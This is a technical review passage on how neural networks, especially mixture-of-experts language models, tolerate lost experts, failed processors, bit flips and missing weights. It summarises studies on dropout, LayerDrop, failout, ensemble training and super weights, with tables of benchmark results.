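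Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *What We Keep of What We Forget*, found the same pattern in accuracy. With half of the experts missing and others promoted, keeping the scale from training raised accuracy by 1.7 to 4.7 percentage points on four models. They count recalculating the weights as a change of scale in OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, because leaving out the missing experts inflates every remaining probability. The perplexities support this for DeepSeek-V2-Lite but not for OLMoE, so the evidence on this smaller mismatch is mixed.

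Promotion also did almost no better than empty slots in DeepSeek-V2-Lite (16.6 against 17.2), even with the right scale. Filling a slot helps only if the new expert's contribution is similar to the old one's.

### When the promoted expert helps

Song and Zheng (2026), in *RAZOR*, derived exact formulas for the effect of losing one expert in a layer with normalized weights. Let c be the layer's original weighted mixture of expert outputs, f_i the output of the lost expert and w_i its weight. If the layer only rescales the survivors, the mixture moves by

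w_i / (1 − w_i) × ‖f_i − c‖.

An expert whose output is close to the mixture is therefore easy to lose, however large that output is. If the layer promotes expert r, the mixture moves by

‖w_i(f_i − c) − w_r(f_r − c)‖ / (1 − w_i + w_r),

where w_r is the promoted expert's score divided by the total score of the experts originally chosen. The change is zero if the two terms in the numerator are equal, which means that the promoted expert pulls the mixture in the same direction as the lost one did, and equally hard. If it pulls in another direction, it can add an error of its own.

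Song and Zheng illustrate this with three equally weighted experts that each output two numbers: A outputs (8, 0), B (3, 4) and C (10, −4). Their average is (7, 0). The next-ranked expert, D, outputs (10, −5) and enters with 0.8 times the weight of each survivor.

| Lost expert | Mixture without D | Error | Mixture with D | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6.5, 0) | 0.50 | (7.5, −1.43) | 1.51 |
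| B | (9, −2) | 2.83 | (9.29, −2.86) | 3.66 |
| C | (5.5, 2) | 2.50 | (6.79, 0) | 0.21 |

Before any failure, C's −4 balances B's 4. The router promotes D whether A or C fails, because its ranking depends on the token and not on which expert failed. If C fails, D restores the balance almost perfectly, since it contributes 0.8 × −5, which is also −4. If A fails, B and C still balance each other, so adding D's −4 leaves the sum unbalanced.

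The formulas cover the loss of one expert at a single layer. When several experts fail, their effects can reinforce or cancel one another, and the expert that would replace a lost one may be missing too. Song and Zheng still used the second formula to choose which experts to remove from real models. GLM-4.7-Flash averaged 44.8 on nine demanding tasks when intact and 40.1 after they removed half of its experts this way. When they removed the least-used half instead, it averaged 27.9, and its score on competition mathematics fell from 31.7 to 0. A hardware fault doesn't select the experts whose loss does the least harm, so the 40.1 average is closer to a best case than to a typical failure.

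### Losing a processor

Large models spread their experts over many processors. If 32 processors each hold an equal share of every layer's experts, the failure of one processor removes 1/32 of each layer's experts. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Huawei's cloud service recovers from such failures and tests whether the service can keep running without the lost experts.

Li and colleagues made experts unavailable in DeepSeek V3, a model with 671 billion weights, and let the router choose the next-best ones. In one scenario, they removed evenly spaced experts, such as every second one. In the other, they removed the experts that the model used most on each task. The table gives the average score on ten benchmarks, in percent, and the score on one of them, GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

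| Fraction lost | Average, evenly spaced | Average, most used | GSM8K, evenly spaced | GSM8K, most used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | 68.3 | 64.1 | 64.1 |
| 1/64 | 67.9 | 68.1 | 63.3 | 65.8 |
| 1/32 | 67.9 | 68.1 | 63.5 | 65.0 |
| 1/16 | 67.8 | 67.5 | 63.7 | 61.6 |
| 1/8 | 66.8 | 66.3 | 58.9 | 54.0 |
| 1/4 | 64.1 | 62.5 | 53.4 | 31.8 |
| 1/2 | 63.1 | 54.2 | 52.3 | 11.1 |

A deployment that spreads its experts across at least 32 processors can therefore lose one processor with hardly any change in these scores. With only four processors, losing one would remove a quarter of the experts and lower the GSM8K score by 11 to 32 points.

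This tolerance holds even though the model was using the lost experts. DeepSeek V3 activates eight of 256 experts in each of 58 layers. If it used them all equally often, losing 1/32 of the experts in each layer would remove at least one of a token's chosen experts in about 23% of the layers, or 13 layers per token. Either the experts that replace them and the rest of the network must make up for most of these losses, or the losses must matter little.

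The second scenario is milder than the worst case. Li and colleagues added up each expert's use over all layers and removed the experts with the same numbers from every layer, but expert 17 in one layer has no particular connection to expert 17 in another. Removing each layer's own most-used experts would probably do more damage.

The average also understates the damage, because most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice. As with deleted layers, a model can still rank the right option first even when it can no longer write out a solution. Ali and colleagues tested a method that replaces experts with their average outputs, which amounts to mean ablation. When they replaced a quarter of the experts, three models kept 92–97% of their multiple-choice accuracy but only 5–65% of their GSM8K scores and 0–17% of their programming scores.

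Huawei's system has three options when a model loses experts. If another processor holds copies of them, the system redirects tokens to the copies and the model loses nothing. Otherwise, it can continue without the lost experts or have a different processor take over and reload the missing weights from disk. Reloading takes about 53 seconds, compared with 83 for a full restart and about 10 for the options that need no reloading. The system can also answer requests with the remaining experts while it reloads the others. *Surviving Partial Rank Failures in Wide Expert-Parallel MoE Inference* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which the service continues at reduced capacity after a failure and later regains the lost capacity.

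All of this depends on detecting the fault. Li and colleagues' system handles obvious failures, such as a processor that stops responding, but not processors that slow down. An expert that returns wrong numbers without raising an error would keep its place in the ranking.

### Losing one of seven whole models

The experts can also be complete language models. *Mixture of Thoughts* (Fein-Ashley, Parikh and colleagues, 2025) combines seven models with seven or eight billion weights each, some specialized in mathematics or Chinese. For each question, a router picks three models. The highest-ranked one writes the answer, drawing at several points on the internal signals of the other two. The researchers trained only the router and these connections.

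They then removed one model at a time without retraining anything. The average score on five benchmarks fell from 60.53 to between 59.08 and 59.96. The mean drop across the seven cases was about 1.0 point. The paper's text gives 0.57, but that is the drop for the least important model. Every reduced system still did better than the best single model, which scored 54.56.

The damage did not match the models' specialties. Removing the Chinese model lowered the score on a Chinese-language benchmark by 0.60, while removing Dolphin-2.9, the best all-round model, lowered it by 1.15. Unlike the experts inside a single model, which have never had to work alone, each of these models can answer any of the questions by itself, at least to some degree, so whichever one the router picks instead is a usable substitute.

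### Super experts

Losing random experts can seem harmless even when a model depends on a few particular ones. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found such experts by looking for extremely large output values in the early layers. They then made each model skip these experts whenever the router chose them, without substituting other experts. For comparison, they also made each model skip the same number of random experts. The scores are averages over several benchmarks, and the reasoning and non-reasoning tests use different benchmarks.

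| Model | Super experts | Intact | Super experts skipped | Random experts skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.3 | 43.9 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, not reasoning | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning | 3 of 6,144 | 69.4 | 4.0 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 75.6 | 1.8 | 75.5 |

After losing experts, DeepSeek-R1 no longer solved any problems from two mathematics competitions, although its perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18. Qwen3-30B-A3B produced repetitive, uninformative text without its super experts.

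Super experts matter because they turn the first token of a text into an attention sink, a token to which many attention heads direct most of their attention by default, regardless of its meaning. The router sends the first token to these experts with exceptionally high scores, and they output huge values that the residual connections carry through nearly all the later layers. When Su and colleagues removed the super experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, the first token lost around 90% of the attention it had received. Losing a super expert therefore disturbs how information reaches every later token, whereas losing an ordinary expert affects mainly the tokens that would have used it.

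Letting the next-ranked experts take over doesn't solve the problem. When Ali and colleagues did this after removing the same two super experts from DeepSeek-V2-Lite, average accuracy on nine tasks fell to 58.0%, compared with 66.8% after the removal of two random experts from the same layers. The replacements may reduce the loss, however. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU dropped by only 2.5 points, compared with 13.3 when Su and colleagues skipped the experts, though the studies may have differed in other ways.

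Not every model has super experts. Ali and colleagues found none in OLMoE or Moonlight, and removing the most likely candidate from OLMoE made no measurable difference. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the developers of LongCat-Flash suppressed the extreme values during training.

The mild losses in DeepSeek V3 are hard to reconcile with super experts. DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3's base model, and Su and colleagues found that such training leaves super experts where they were, so V3 probably has the same ten super experts as R1. If they were scattered at random over 32 processors, losing one processor would remove at least one super expert about 27% of the time. Losing half of all experts would remove about five, yet V3 still averaged 63.1% after losing every second expert. Promotion may have helped, or the removed half may not have included the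 most important super experts. Some of the ten may also be shared experts, which process every token and which the test left in place. Li and colleagues tried only one evenly spaced set for each fraction, so their results don't settle the question.

Usage is a poor guide to which experts need protection. Operators usually duplicate the busiest experts to balance the load, but in DeepSeek-V2-Lite the more important super expert was in the least-used half of the experts in its layer. When Ali and colleagues removed the least-used half of all experts but kept that one, accuracy was more than five points higher than when they removed it too.

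### Why specialization works against substitution

Suppose a layer's 256 experts were 128 identical pairs. Losing any one expert would do no harm as long as the router could redirect that expert's inputs to its twin, but the model would store 256 experts and have the abilities of 128. Developers instead want every expert to add something new. The same conflict between diversity and overlap exists among the members of an ensemble.

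*DeepSeekMoE* (2024) presented a design intended to make experts more specialized. When its developers disabled the experts that the router ranked highest, predictions got worse faster than in a larger model of an older design, GShard. They took this as evidence that the experts were less redundant and each was harder to replace. *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026) reports that redundancy also depends on how strongly training pushes the router to use all experts equally.

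For each expert they removed from DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Ali and colleagues searched the same layer for a substitute, meaning a surviving expert whose output could predict the removed expert's output once each number was rescaled and shifted. With half of the experts gone, they found an acceptable match for only three of the 832 removed experts. To check that the search could find matches, they planted 24 rescaled copies, and it found all of them.

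Other evidence suggests that experts are fairly interchangeable. *UniPool* (2026) replaced the router with random choice in one layer at a time, in the deeper half of each model. Averaged over the layers tested, accuracy fell by only 1.0 to 1.6 points in three models. These results are compatible if choosing the wrong experts in one layer is like deleting a middle layer, which a model with residual connections can usually tolerate. Mistakes in many layers can add up, and the test did not cover the early layers that contain the super experts.

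Because experts specialize, a model's performance on a task depends on which experts it loses as well as how many. Cheng and colleagues removed half of the experts from a version of OLMoE, choosing those least active on general web text, and its GSM8K score dropped from 36.2% to zero. Ali and colleagues removed half from another version, but chose them using mathematical word problems, and that model kept 97% of its original score.

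## Can training make a network better at working without some of its parts?

Training can make a network better at working without some of its parts if it simulates the kind of failure that later occurs. Removing random parts of the network throughout training forces it to learn weights that work without them. The network then tolerates similar failures in use, often with little or no drop in accuracy when all its parts work. But ensemble members that train together on their combined output can come to depend on one another so heavily that losing some of them ruins the result.

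### Dropping units

Dropout, the best-known of these methods, sets each unit's output to zero with some probability p during a training step, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error of the thinned network. Each step silences a new random set of units. When the trained network is used, every unit is active. Webb, Reynolds and colleagues (2019), in *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble*, quote one of the original motives for dropout, which is that a unit has to be useful by itself if other units may not be there to correct its mistakes.

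Suppose the contributions of two units, a and b, should add up to 10. Without dropout, 30 and −20 are as good as 5 and 5. Now suppose training drops each unit with probability p and divides the surviving contributions by 1 − p, which keeps the average total at a + b. The average squared error becomes

(10 − a − b)² + p/(1 − p) × (a² + b²).

The a² + b² term penalizes large contributions. With p = 0.1, the penalty is 5.6 for contributions of 5 and 5, but 144 for 30 and −20. If 100 units contribute 0.1 each, the penalty falls to 0.11. Dropout therefore spreads the work over many units. Under El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's bound, extra neurons can increase tolerance only when the work is spread this way.

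The penalty also pulls every contribution towards zero, which reduces accuracy somewhat. With two units, each contributes about 4.74 in the best solution, so the intact network outputs 9.47 instead of 10. With 100 units it outputs 9.99, so at least in this example, the loss of accuracy nearly disappears when there are many units.

### Dropping layers

Stochastic depth does the same with the blocks of a residual network. For each small batch of training examples, it skips a random set of blocks, and the residual connections carry the signal past them. *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth* (2016) introduced the method to make very deep networks easier to train, not to prepare them for failures. Later blocks need the features that earlier ones extract, so training skips the later ones more often. Block l of L stays active with probability

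1 − (l/L)(1 − p_L),

where p_L is the probability for the last block. If p_L is 0.2, a block halfway through is active 60% of the time.

Korol, Beck and Castrillon (2025), in *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference*, wanted to save energy on small devices by skipping blocks on purpose. They compared versions of ResNet-110, which has 54 blocks, trained with and without stochastic depth. Across 500 sets of skipped blocks, average accuracy fell much less in the version trained with stochastic depth. That version lost only 0.23 percentage points when they skipped the 20 blocks whose individual removal did the least harm. With 36 blocks skipped, it lost about ten points.

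Veit and colleagues had found a severe loss after deleting 20 blocks at random from an ordinary network of the same depth. Korol and colleagues instead used the test images to choose which blocks to skip, which makes their result look somewhat better than it would on new images. With 37 blocks skipped, the best and worst sets of blocks differed by almost 50 points, and a fault might hit any set.

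Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019), in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, adapted the idea to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Their method, LayerDrop, drops each layer with the same probability, usually 0.2. It improved the perplexity of an intact 16-layer language model from 18.7 to 18.3. After they removed every other layer, perplexity on validation text was 20.8, and retraining the remaining eight layers improved it only to 20.6. Models trained without LayerDrop did poorly after such deletions.

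Removing consecutive layers still harmed the model, especially when they made up its first or last half. Fan and colleagues explain that such a model can no longer process its input or turn its internal signal into a prediction. Long gaps are also rare in training. At a drop rate of 0.2, one layer is often missing between two intact ones, but a particular run of eight is missing only about 2.6 times in a million. Fan and colleagues recommend a higher drop rate for heavier losses. The matching rate for a model of N layers that will run with r of them is 1 − r/N, or 0.5 for eight layers out of 16.

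These experiments measured only output quality, so they cannot distinguish passive redundancy from self-repair. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair even in a model trained without dropout.

### Dropping whole machines

A network can also run across several machines, for example from a sensor through nearby servers to a data centre. If one machine crashes, the network loses all the layers on it at once. In *ResiliNet*, Yousefpour, Nguyen and colleagues add links that bypass each vulnerable machine and train the network with failout, which simulates whole machines shutting down.

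During training, machine i fails with a set probability on each batch. The next machine receives machine i's output, Y_i, if it works, and machine i−1's output, Y_(i−1), if it fails. The later layers learn to work with this less processed signal. In use, the system has to detect a crash before it can bypass the failed machine, for instance by checking whether each machine is still sending regular signals.

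In one test, a network with ten hidden layers split across four machines identified 12 physical activities from body-sensor data. The fourth machine represented the data centre and never failed. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Failed machines | No protection | Links always on, no failout | Links used only after a crash, failout | Links always on, failout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.85 | 97.90 | 97.77 | 97.85 |
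| 1 | 7.95 | 64.42 | 93.26 | 97.35 |
| 2 | 7.99 | 22.49 | 95.59 | 94.32 |
| 3 | 8.10 | 92.48 | 97.12 | 97.74 |
| 1 and 3 | 7.98 | 60.13 | 91.12 | 97.33 |
| 1 and 2 | 7.93 | 8.20 | 8.12 | 8.02 |

The effect of failout is clearest in the two versions whose links are always on. When machine 2 failed, accuracy was 22.49% without failout and 94.32% with it. The bypass alone was not enough because, without failout, the network had never trained on the bypassed signal alone. When machines 1 and 2 both failed, every version fell to the level of guessing. Each link skips only one machine, so the signal had no route past both, and training cannot fix that.

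Failout helped less with MobileNet, an image network spread over three machines. When the middle machine failed, the accuracy of the failout version that used its links only after a crash fell from 87.75% to 59.18%, below the 62.76% of the version without failout. Accuracy was 75.65% with failout and the links always on, but that version sends more data between machines even when none has failed.

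Yousefpour and colleagues also varied the failout rate on two image networks. In the columns for frequent failures, the two vulnerable machines fail 20% and 15% of the time.

| Failout rate | MobileNet, no failures | MobileNet, frequent failures | ResNet-18, no failures | ResNet-18, frequent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88.23 | 70.32 | 91.94 | 78.82 |
| 10% | 88.53 | 73.16 | 91.43 | 77.03 |
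| 30% | 87.75 | 79.93 | 88.44 | 76.97 |
| 50% | 84.60 | 79.35 | 85.79 | 76.65 |

Raising the rate from 5% to 30% was worthwhile for MobileNet, which lost half a point without failures but gained almost ten with them. ResNet-18 lost 3.5 points without failures and gained nothing with them. It may have needed less preparation because it already has residual connections inside each machine's share of the network, but the experiment did not test this. Engineers therefore have to tune the rate for each network.

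### When members train together

Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, found that ensembles performed worse when their members were trained together to minimize the error of the combined output, even though that is the output that matters in the end. Five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.10% accuracy on ImageNet after separate training and 62.74% after joint training.

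The reason lies in how the ensemble's error depends on its members. If member j outputs f_j, the average output is f̄ and the correct answer is y, then

(f̄ − y)² = average of (f_j − y)² − average of (f_j − f̄)².

The ensemble's error equals the average error of its members minus their diversity, which is how far they spread around their own average. Suppose two members both correctly output 10. If one shifts to 110 and the other to −90, the average is still 10. The members' average error and their diversity both rise to 10,000, so they cancel. Separate training would penalize this shift, but joint training does not. Jeffares and colleagues call this effect learner collusion. If the second member then fails and the combiner leaves it out, the output jumps from 10 to 110.

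To test for this dependence, they trained ensembles of small networks on four prediction tasks with a mixed objective,

(1 − β) × average member error + β × ensemble error,

so that β = 0 means separate training and β = 1 fully joint training. They then removed 20%, 40% or 60% of the members at random, 100 times for each ensemble. The removals did serious harm only when β was close to 1 and had little effect otherwise. Near β = 1, about half of the diversity also disappeared when they subtracted each member's constant offset, like the +100 and −100 in the example. Much of the apparent diversity was therefore artificial.

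Giving a small weight to each member's own error seems to be enough to prevent the problem. Webb and colleagues trained 256 tiny networks, with four hidden units each, to classify pictures of clothing. After separate training, the ensemble tolerated missing members well but had an error rate of 16.3%. Fully joint training almost matched the 10.2% error rate of a single large network, but accuracy fell rapidly when members were missing. With β = 0.99, the ensemble was as accurate as after fully joint training, and it remained so with more than half of its members missing. In the example with outputs of 110 and −90, β = 0.99 would add 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 to the objective, so training would discourage the shift.

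Joint training was worth considering only because those members were so weak. An ensemble of four much larger image networks had an error rate of 17.8% after separate training, 20.3% at β = 0.9 and 22.1% after joint training. With strong members, separate training gives both better accuracy and the independence that fault tolerance requires.

One possible remedy for collusion is to drop members at random during joint training, which applies dropout to whole networks. When Jeffares and colleagues tried this, collusion decreased, but each member learned from fewer examples and became weaker, so the ensemble was no more accurate. They did not report whether these ensembles worked better when members were missing.

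### Does the tolerance carry over to other faults?

The evidence is indirect because none of these experiments trained a network on one kind of fault and tested it on another. Some of it comes from networks trained without simulated faults. A common approach is to add a penalty on large weights to the training objective. Tikhonov regularization penalizes the sum of the squared weights, and Lasso the sum of their absolute values. Duddu and colleagues note that dropout approximates the Tikhonov penalty, as the term a² + b² in the earlier example suggests.

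Their own 2019 method regularized the network differently. They first trained the layers that extract features from an image alongside two helper networks. One learned to rebuild the image from the features, and the other learned to distinguish the features from normally distributed random numbers. The feature layers learned to make the first task easier and the second harder. They then attached a classifier and trained the whole network as usual. The table gives its accuracy with a large share of weights or units stuck at zero.

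| Training method | 60% of weights at zero | 68% of units at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Helper networks | 84.36% | 84.60% |
| Tikhonov | 81.66% | 78.51% |
| Lasso | 61.42% | 51.09% |

Some of the new method's advantage probably has nothing to do with faults. A fully connected network trained on clothing images scored 90.25% with the new method and 88.52% with Tikhonov when nothing was broken. If the fault tests used the same networks, 1.7 of the 2.7 points between them in the weight test existed before any faults were introduced. Penalties that are too strong can also reduce accuracy even without faults. In a separate test, raising the Tikhonov penalty from 0.0001 to 0.1 lowered fault-free accuracy from 89.89% to 65.74%.

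Training a network to resist altered inputs does not seem to help it tolerate broken weights. Adversarial training uses images with small changes designed to cause mistakes, so that the network learns to resist them. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) adversarially trained a small network to read handwritten digits, then set a growing share of its weights to zero. It began to fail at lower fault rates than an ordinarily trained network, and the gap became noticeable once more than 20% of the weights were zero. They suggest that faults disturb the decision boundary more easily after adversarial training, but they did not test this explanation.

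They also pruned the adversarially trained network, removing its smallest weights and retraining the rest. Fault tolerance showed no clear pattern as pruning increased. With 40% of the remaining weights set to zero, accuracy averaged over only five runs was 70% without pruning, 94% after pruning 40% of the weights and 72% after pruning 80%. The standard deviation for the unpruned network was 31 points, so accuracy evidently depended as much on which weights failed as on how many.

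All the faults in these tests removed part of the network. Training a network to work without any one unit does not prepare it for a unit that outputs a huge wrong value, which can happen when an exponent bit flips.

Hardware can avoid this mismatch by turning wrong values into missing ones. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) trains transformers for circuits that add up long series of products and discard the last few when they detect an error. During training, it divides the numbers entering each large matrix multiplication into blocks of four and sets each block to zero with a probability of up to 0.2. Each training sequence gets a new random pattern of zeroed blocks, so the model cannot adapt to one set of faults. The simulation adds no faults to the residual additions or the final prediction step, so a real system would have to protect these in some other way.

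Networks that run on analog chips need different preparation because these chips make small errors in nearly every calculation. *ABNAT* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains transformers with simulated noise. Retraining a whole model for each type of chip can be expensive, so *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights to adapt to the hardware's errors. In tests on two Llama models, reshaping the inputs to reduce these errors improved the results of this training under noise.

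## Which faults bring down a network in spite of its redundancy?

Redundancy protects a network against the loss of an ordinary part, because the intact parts still supply most of the summed output. It does little against a part that adds an enormous error to that sum. A single flipped bit can make almost any weight in a language model produce such an error. Some models also have a handful of weights, among billions, whose loss alone ruins the model.

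### How one extreme value spreads

How large a weight becomes after a bit flip depends on the number format. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026) show in *From Arithmetic to Logic* that flipping exponent bit j (counting from 0) multiplies or divides a weight by 2^(2^j). The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in language models, has eight exponent bits, so flipping the top one changes a weight by a factor of 2^128. Float16, another 16-bit format, has only five, so the factor is 2^16, or 65,536. Flipping the top bit turns a weight of 0.5 into 1.7 × 10^38 in bfloat16 and in the 32-bit format, but only into 32,768 in float16.

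Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, traced the effect of a bit flip in one weight of a language model's MLP. The model used that weight to process every token, so the flip corrupted one number in each token's signal. The next matrix mixed that number into all the others, and soon every number for every token was wrong.

The residual connection can carry x past a missing layer, but it doesn't protect against a layer whose output f(x) is enormous. The x in the sum x + f(x) then hardly matters, and the connection carries the corrupted sum to every later layer and to the output. The paths that bypass the faulty layer don't help, because they all run through the same sum.

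Language models normalize the signal before each half of a layer processes it, which limits the error but doesn't remove it. For example, an error might add 1,000 to the first number in the signal (1, −1, 1, −1). RMS normalization, a common method, divides each number by the square root of the average square, here about 500, and gives roughly (2, −0.002, 0.002, −0.002). The extreme value is now small, but the other three numbers have almost vanished, along with the information they carried. In a signal of 4,096 numbers, one dominant value becomes 64 (the square root of 4,096) and the rest shrink towards zero.

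Normalization also changes only the copy passed to the layer, so the running sum stays at 1,001. A later layer would have to add about −1,000 to cancel the error, but normalization keeps its inputs at an ordinary size, so its output is usually too small. Rounding adds to the loss because float16 can represent only even numbers between 2,048 and 4,096, so adding 0.9 to 2,050 changes nothing.

An attention head decides which earlier tokens to draw on by comparing their signals with the current token's. If one corrupted weight dominates every signal, they all point along the same line after normalization, and comparing them reveals almost nothing about the words. A fault in a single calculation does less damage because it corrupts only one token's signal at first. In the example that Sun and colleagues traced, the next normalization layer kept the error from spreading. However, the model caches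 what attention needs from each token, so a corrupted entry can still affect the rest of the answer.

When a value grows too large for the number format, the computer records it as infinity, and a calculation such as infinity minus infinity then gives NaN ("not a number"). Any sum that includes NaN is also NaN, so a single residual addition passes it on. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes such values spreading through both attention and MLPs.

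The type of normalization may affect how well a model tolerates faults. Chai and colleagues found GPT-2 slightly more resilient than the much larger Qwen3-1.7B, and attribute this to GPT-2's normalization, which subtracts the mean before dividing. That explanation is doubtful when the fault produces a single extreme value. In the example above, GPT-2's method gives about (1.73, −0.58, −0.57, −0.58), so the three intact numbers are still almost indistinguishable. Subtracting the mean would help more if the fault pushed all the numbers in the same direction.

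### What an average loss of 2% conceals

At the supercomputing conference SC25, Sun and colleagues presented the largest test of language models described here so far, with over 13 million injected faults. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Falcon3 with seven or eight billion weights, as well as some specialized models. Each run had one fault, which flipped one or two bits in a calculated value or two bits in a stored weight. They left out single flips in stored weights because they assumed the memory corrects those.

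On average, performance fell by only 2.28%. The worst result was a 13.09% drop for Qwen2.5-7B on the word problems of GSM8K after faults in stored weights. This is close to the 12.5% chance that two random flips in a 16-bit weight include the top exponent bit. On the same problems, 13.28% of outputs after such faults contained repeated or meaningless tokens. Most of these came from flips in the two highest bits, and none came from flips confined to the fraction bits. It seems that Qwen failed almost every time the top exponent bit of a random weight flipped, and that nearly all other flips were harmless. Falcon3-7B lost less, 9.36%, so it may have tolerated some flips of the top exponent bit.

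As with deleted layers and lost experts, multiple-choice tests understate the damage. Scores on them fell by 1.65% on average, compared with 3.2% on tasks where the model writes its answer. When a model writes, each wrong token becomes input for the tokens after it, though the model can sometimes recover. Faults in calculations while the model wrote out its reasoning hardly changed its final answers to the word problems.

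Wen and colleagues injected faults at a fixed rate per bit instead of one at a time. They tested models with one to eight billion weights on competition mathematics and programming, running each setting ten times. They sorted the bad outputs into four kinds: meaningless tokens, drifting between languages, fluent text with faulty logic, and stopping early. In programming, faulty logic was the most common problem at rates up to 10^-9. At higher rates, every corrupted output was meaningless.

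This threshold roughly matches the earlier inference. A model with seven billion weights has seven billion top exponent bits, so on average about seven of them flip at a rate of 10^-9, and 0.7 at 10^-10. The results at the lowest rates are less informative because few runs contain any flipped bits. At 10^-12, a model of that size with 16-bit weights would have one in only about one run in ten, so most of the faulty logic at that rate was probably the models' ordinary mistakes.

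Wen and colleagues collected estimates of memory error rates, which range from 10^-12 to 10^-11 for data-centre memory with error correction and from 10^-10 to 10^-8 for on-chip memory. Lowering the voltage to save energy can raise the rate to 10^-7, and radiation can raise it to 10^-5.

When each bit has a fixed chance of flipping, making a network larger can make it more fragile. Bacellar and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to read handwritten digits and flipped bits in their 32-bit weights at a rate of 10^-5. The network with 1,024 hidden neurons lost nearly 40% of its accuracy, while the one with 64 held up well. They attribute this to errors building up when a neuron adds many inputs. The number of faults may also contribute, since the larger network has about 813,000 weights and about eight of their top exponent bits flip in each run, compared with 0.5 in the smaller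 one. Extra neurons can compensate for one that crashes, but they also add weights that a bit flip can make enormous. Sun and colleagues saw no clear effect of size in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, but they injected one fault per run regardless of model size.

On a real GPU, many faults never reach the output because they stop the program. When Chai and colleagues flipped one bit in a register, about 15% to 30% of runs crashed or gave a wrong output, depending on the model. With eight flips, more than 75% did. Over 90% of the crashes came from illegal memory addresses, which spare capacity inside the model can't help with. Silent errors depended heavily on which bit was flipped. Flipping the top exponent bit caused them in 23.4% of runs for GPT-2 and 24.2% for Llama 3.2, compared with under 1% for a low-order bit.

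### The most sensitive layers

*Not All Errors Are Equal*, by Huang, Di and Li (2026), studies how errors spread in three models (Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek 7B and Gemma 7B) on 13 tasks, with ten injections per test question. Averaged over the models, a single bit flip lowered accuracy by up to 4.25 points on multiple-choice tasks and 5.01 points on tasks with written answers. Flipping the top exponent bit was again especially harmful. On a set of yes-or-no questions, Phi-3.5-mini scored 62.8% when that bit flipped, compared with at least 80.5% when any other bit did.

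The studies disagree about which part of a model is most sensitive, partly because they injected different faults.

| Study | Fault | Most sensitive | Least sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai and colleagues | One flip in a GPU register | Output layer; in some models, also the first layer | Normalization |
| Huang and colleagues | One flip in a calculated value | Last three or four layers; the matrix that narrows the MLP's signal | The matrix that widens the MLP's signal |
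| Wen and colleagues | Flips at a fixed rate in one component's weights | Attention and MLPs | Token embeddings |

No later layer can correct a mistake in the output layer. In Qwen3-0.6B, more than 18% of the errors that reached this layer's output made the model's answer wrong. For attention and MLPs, the share was about 3–6% across the models, and for normalization it was generally below 2%. In Llama 3.2 3B, the first layer also had a high error rate, near 30%, but in the smaller Llama 3.2 1B every layer stayed below 10%.

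Huang and colleagues similarly attribute the sensitivity of the last layers to having less processing after them that could weaken an error. The difference was small, however. On a set of science questions, Phi scored 81.3–82.2% with a fault in one of its first 29 layers and 80.2–80.4% with a fault in one of the last three.

In the last layer, the narrowing matrix was the most vulnerable to faults. A fault there lowered Phi's score on the yes-or-no questions from 84.0% to 76.8%. Huang and colleagues suggest that narrowing a signal concentrates an error, while widening it spreads the error over more numbers. The narrowing matrix's output is also added directly to the residual sum, which may contribute to the vulnerability.

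The third row of the table is harder to interpret because MLPs typically hold over 60% of a model's weights, so they receive the most flips when every bit is equally likely to flip. Their sensitivity in that experiment may reflect their size more than the harm each flip does.

Routers in mixture-of-experts models are tiny, but all the experts depend on them. When Sun and colleagues flipped two bits in a router weight, the choice of experts changed in 78.6% of runs, and the translated text also changed in 47.4% of those runs. Translation quality fell by only about 2%, so choosing a different expert usually does much less harm than an enormous number in the residual sum.

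### Super weights

A network can also fail when it loses an extreme value it depends on. In 2024, Mengxia Yu and colleagues reported that removing a single weight, a "super weight", could raise a language model's perplexity by orders of magnitude. Super weights produce huge activations at fixed positions, much as super experts do in mixture-of-experts models.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the test in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, setting the published super weights to zero in five models. Perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all five. In OLMo-1B it rose 3,663-fold, and accuracy on four-choice science questions fell from 60.7% to 27.0%, close to guessing. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, yet accuracy on the same questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

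When Subramanian and colleagues ran OLMo-1B on 1,000 samples of text, the same nine weights produced the largest spikes every time, so the dependence does not come from particular inputs.

They then zeroed the largest weights in five other models and saw no measurable effect. They conclude that not every language model has this weakness, but their evidence is weak. They picked these weights by size alone, without looking for activation spikes, so they may have missed the real super weights. One of the five models, Llama-3.1-8B, is a close relative of Llama-3-8B, which does collapse without its super weights. The test does show that a large weight is not necessarily essential.

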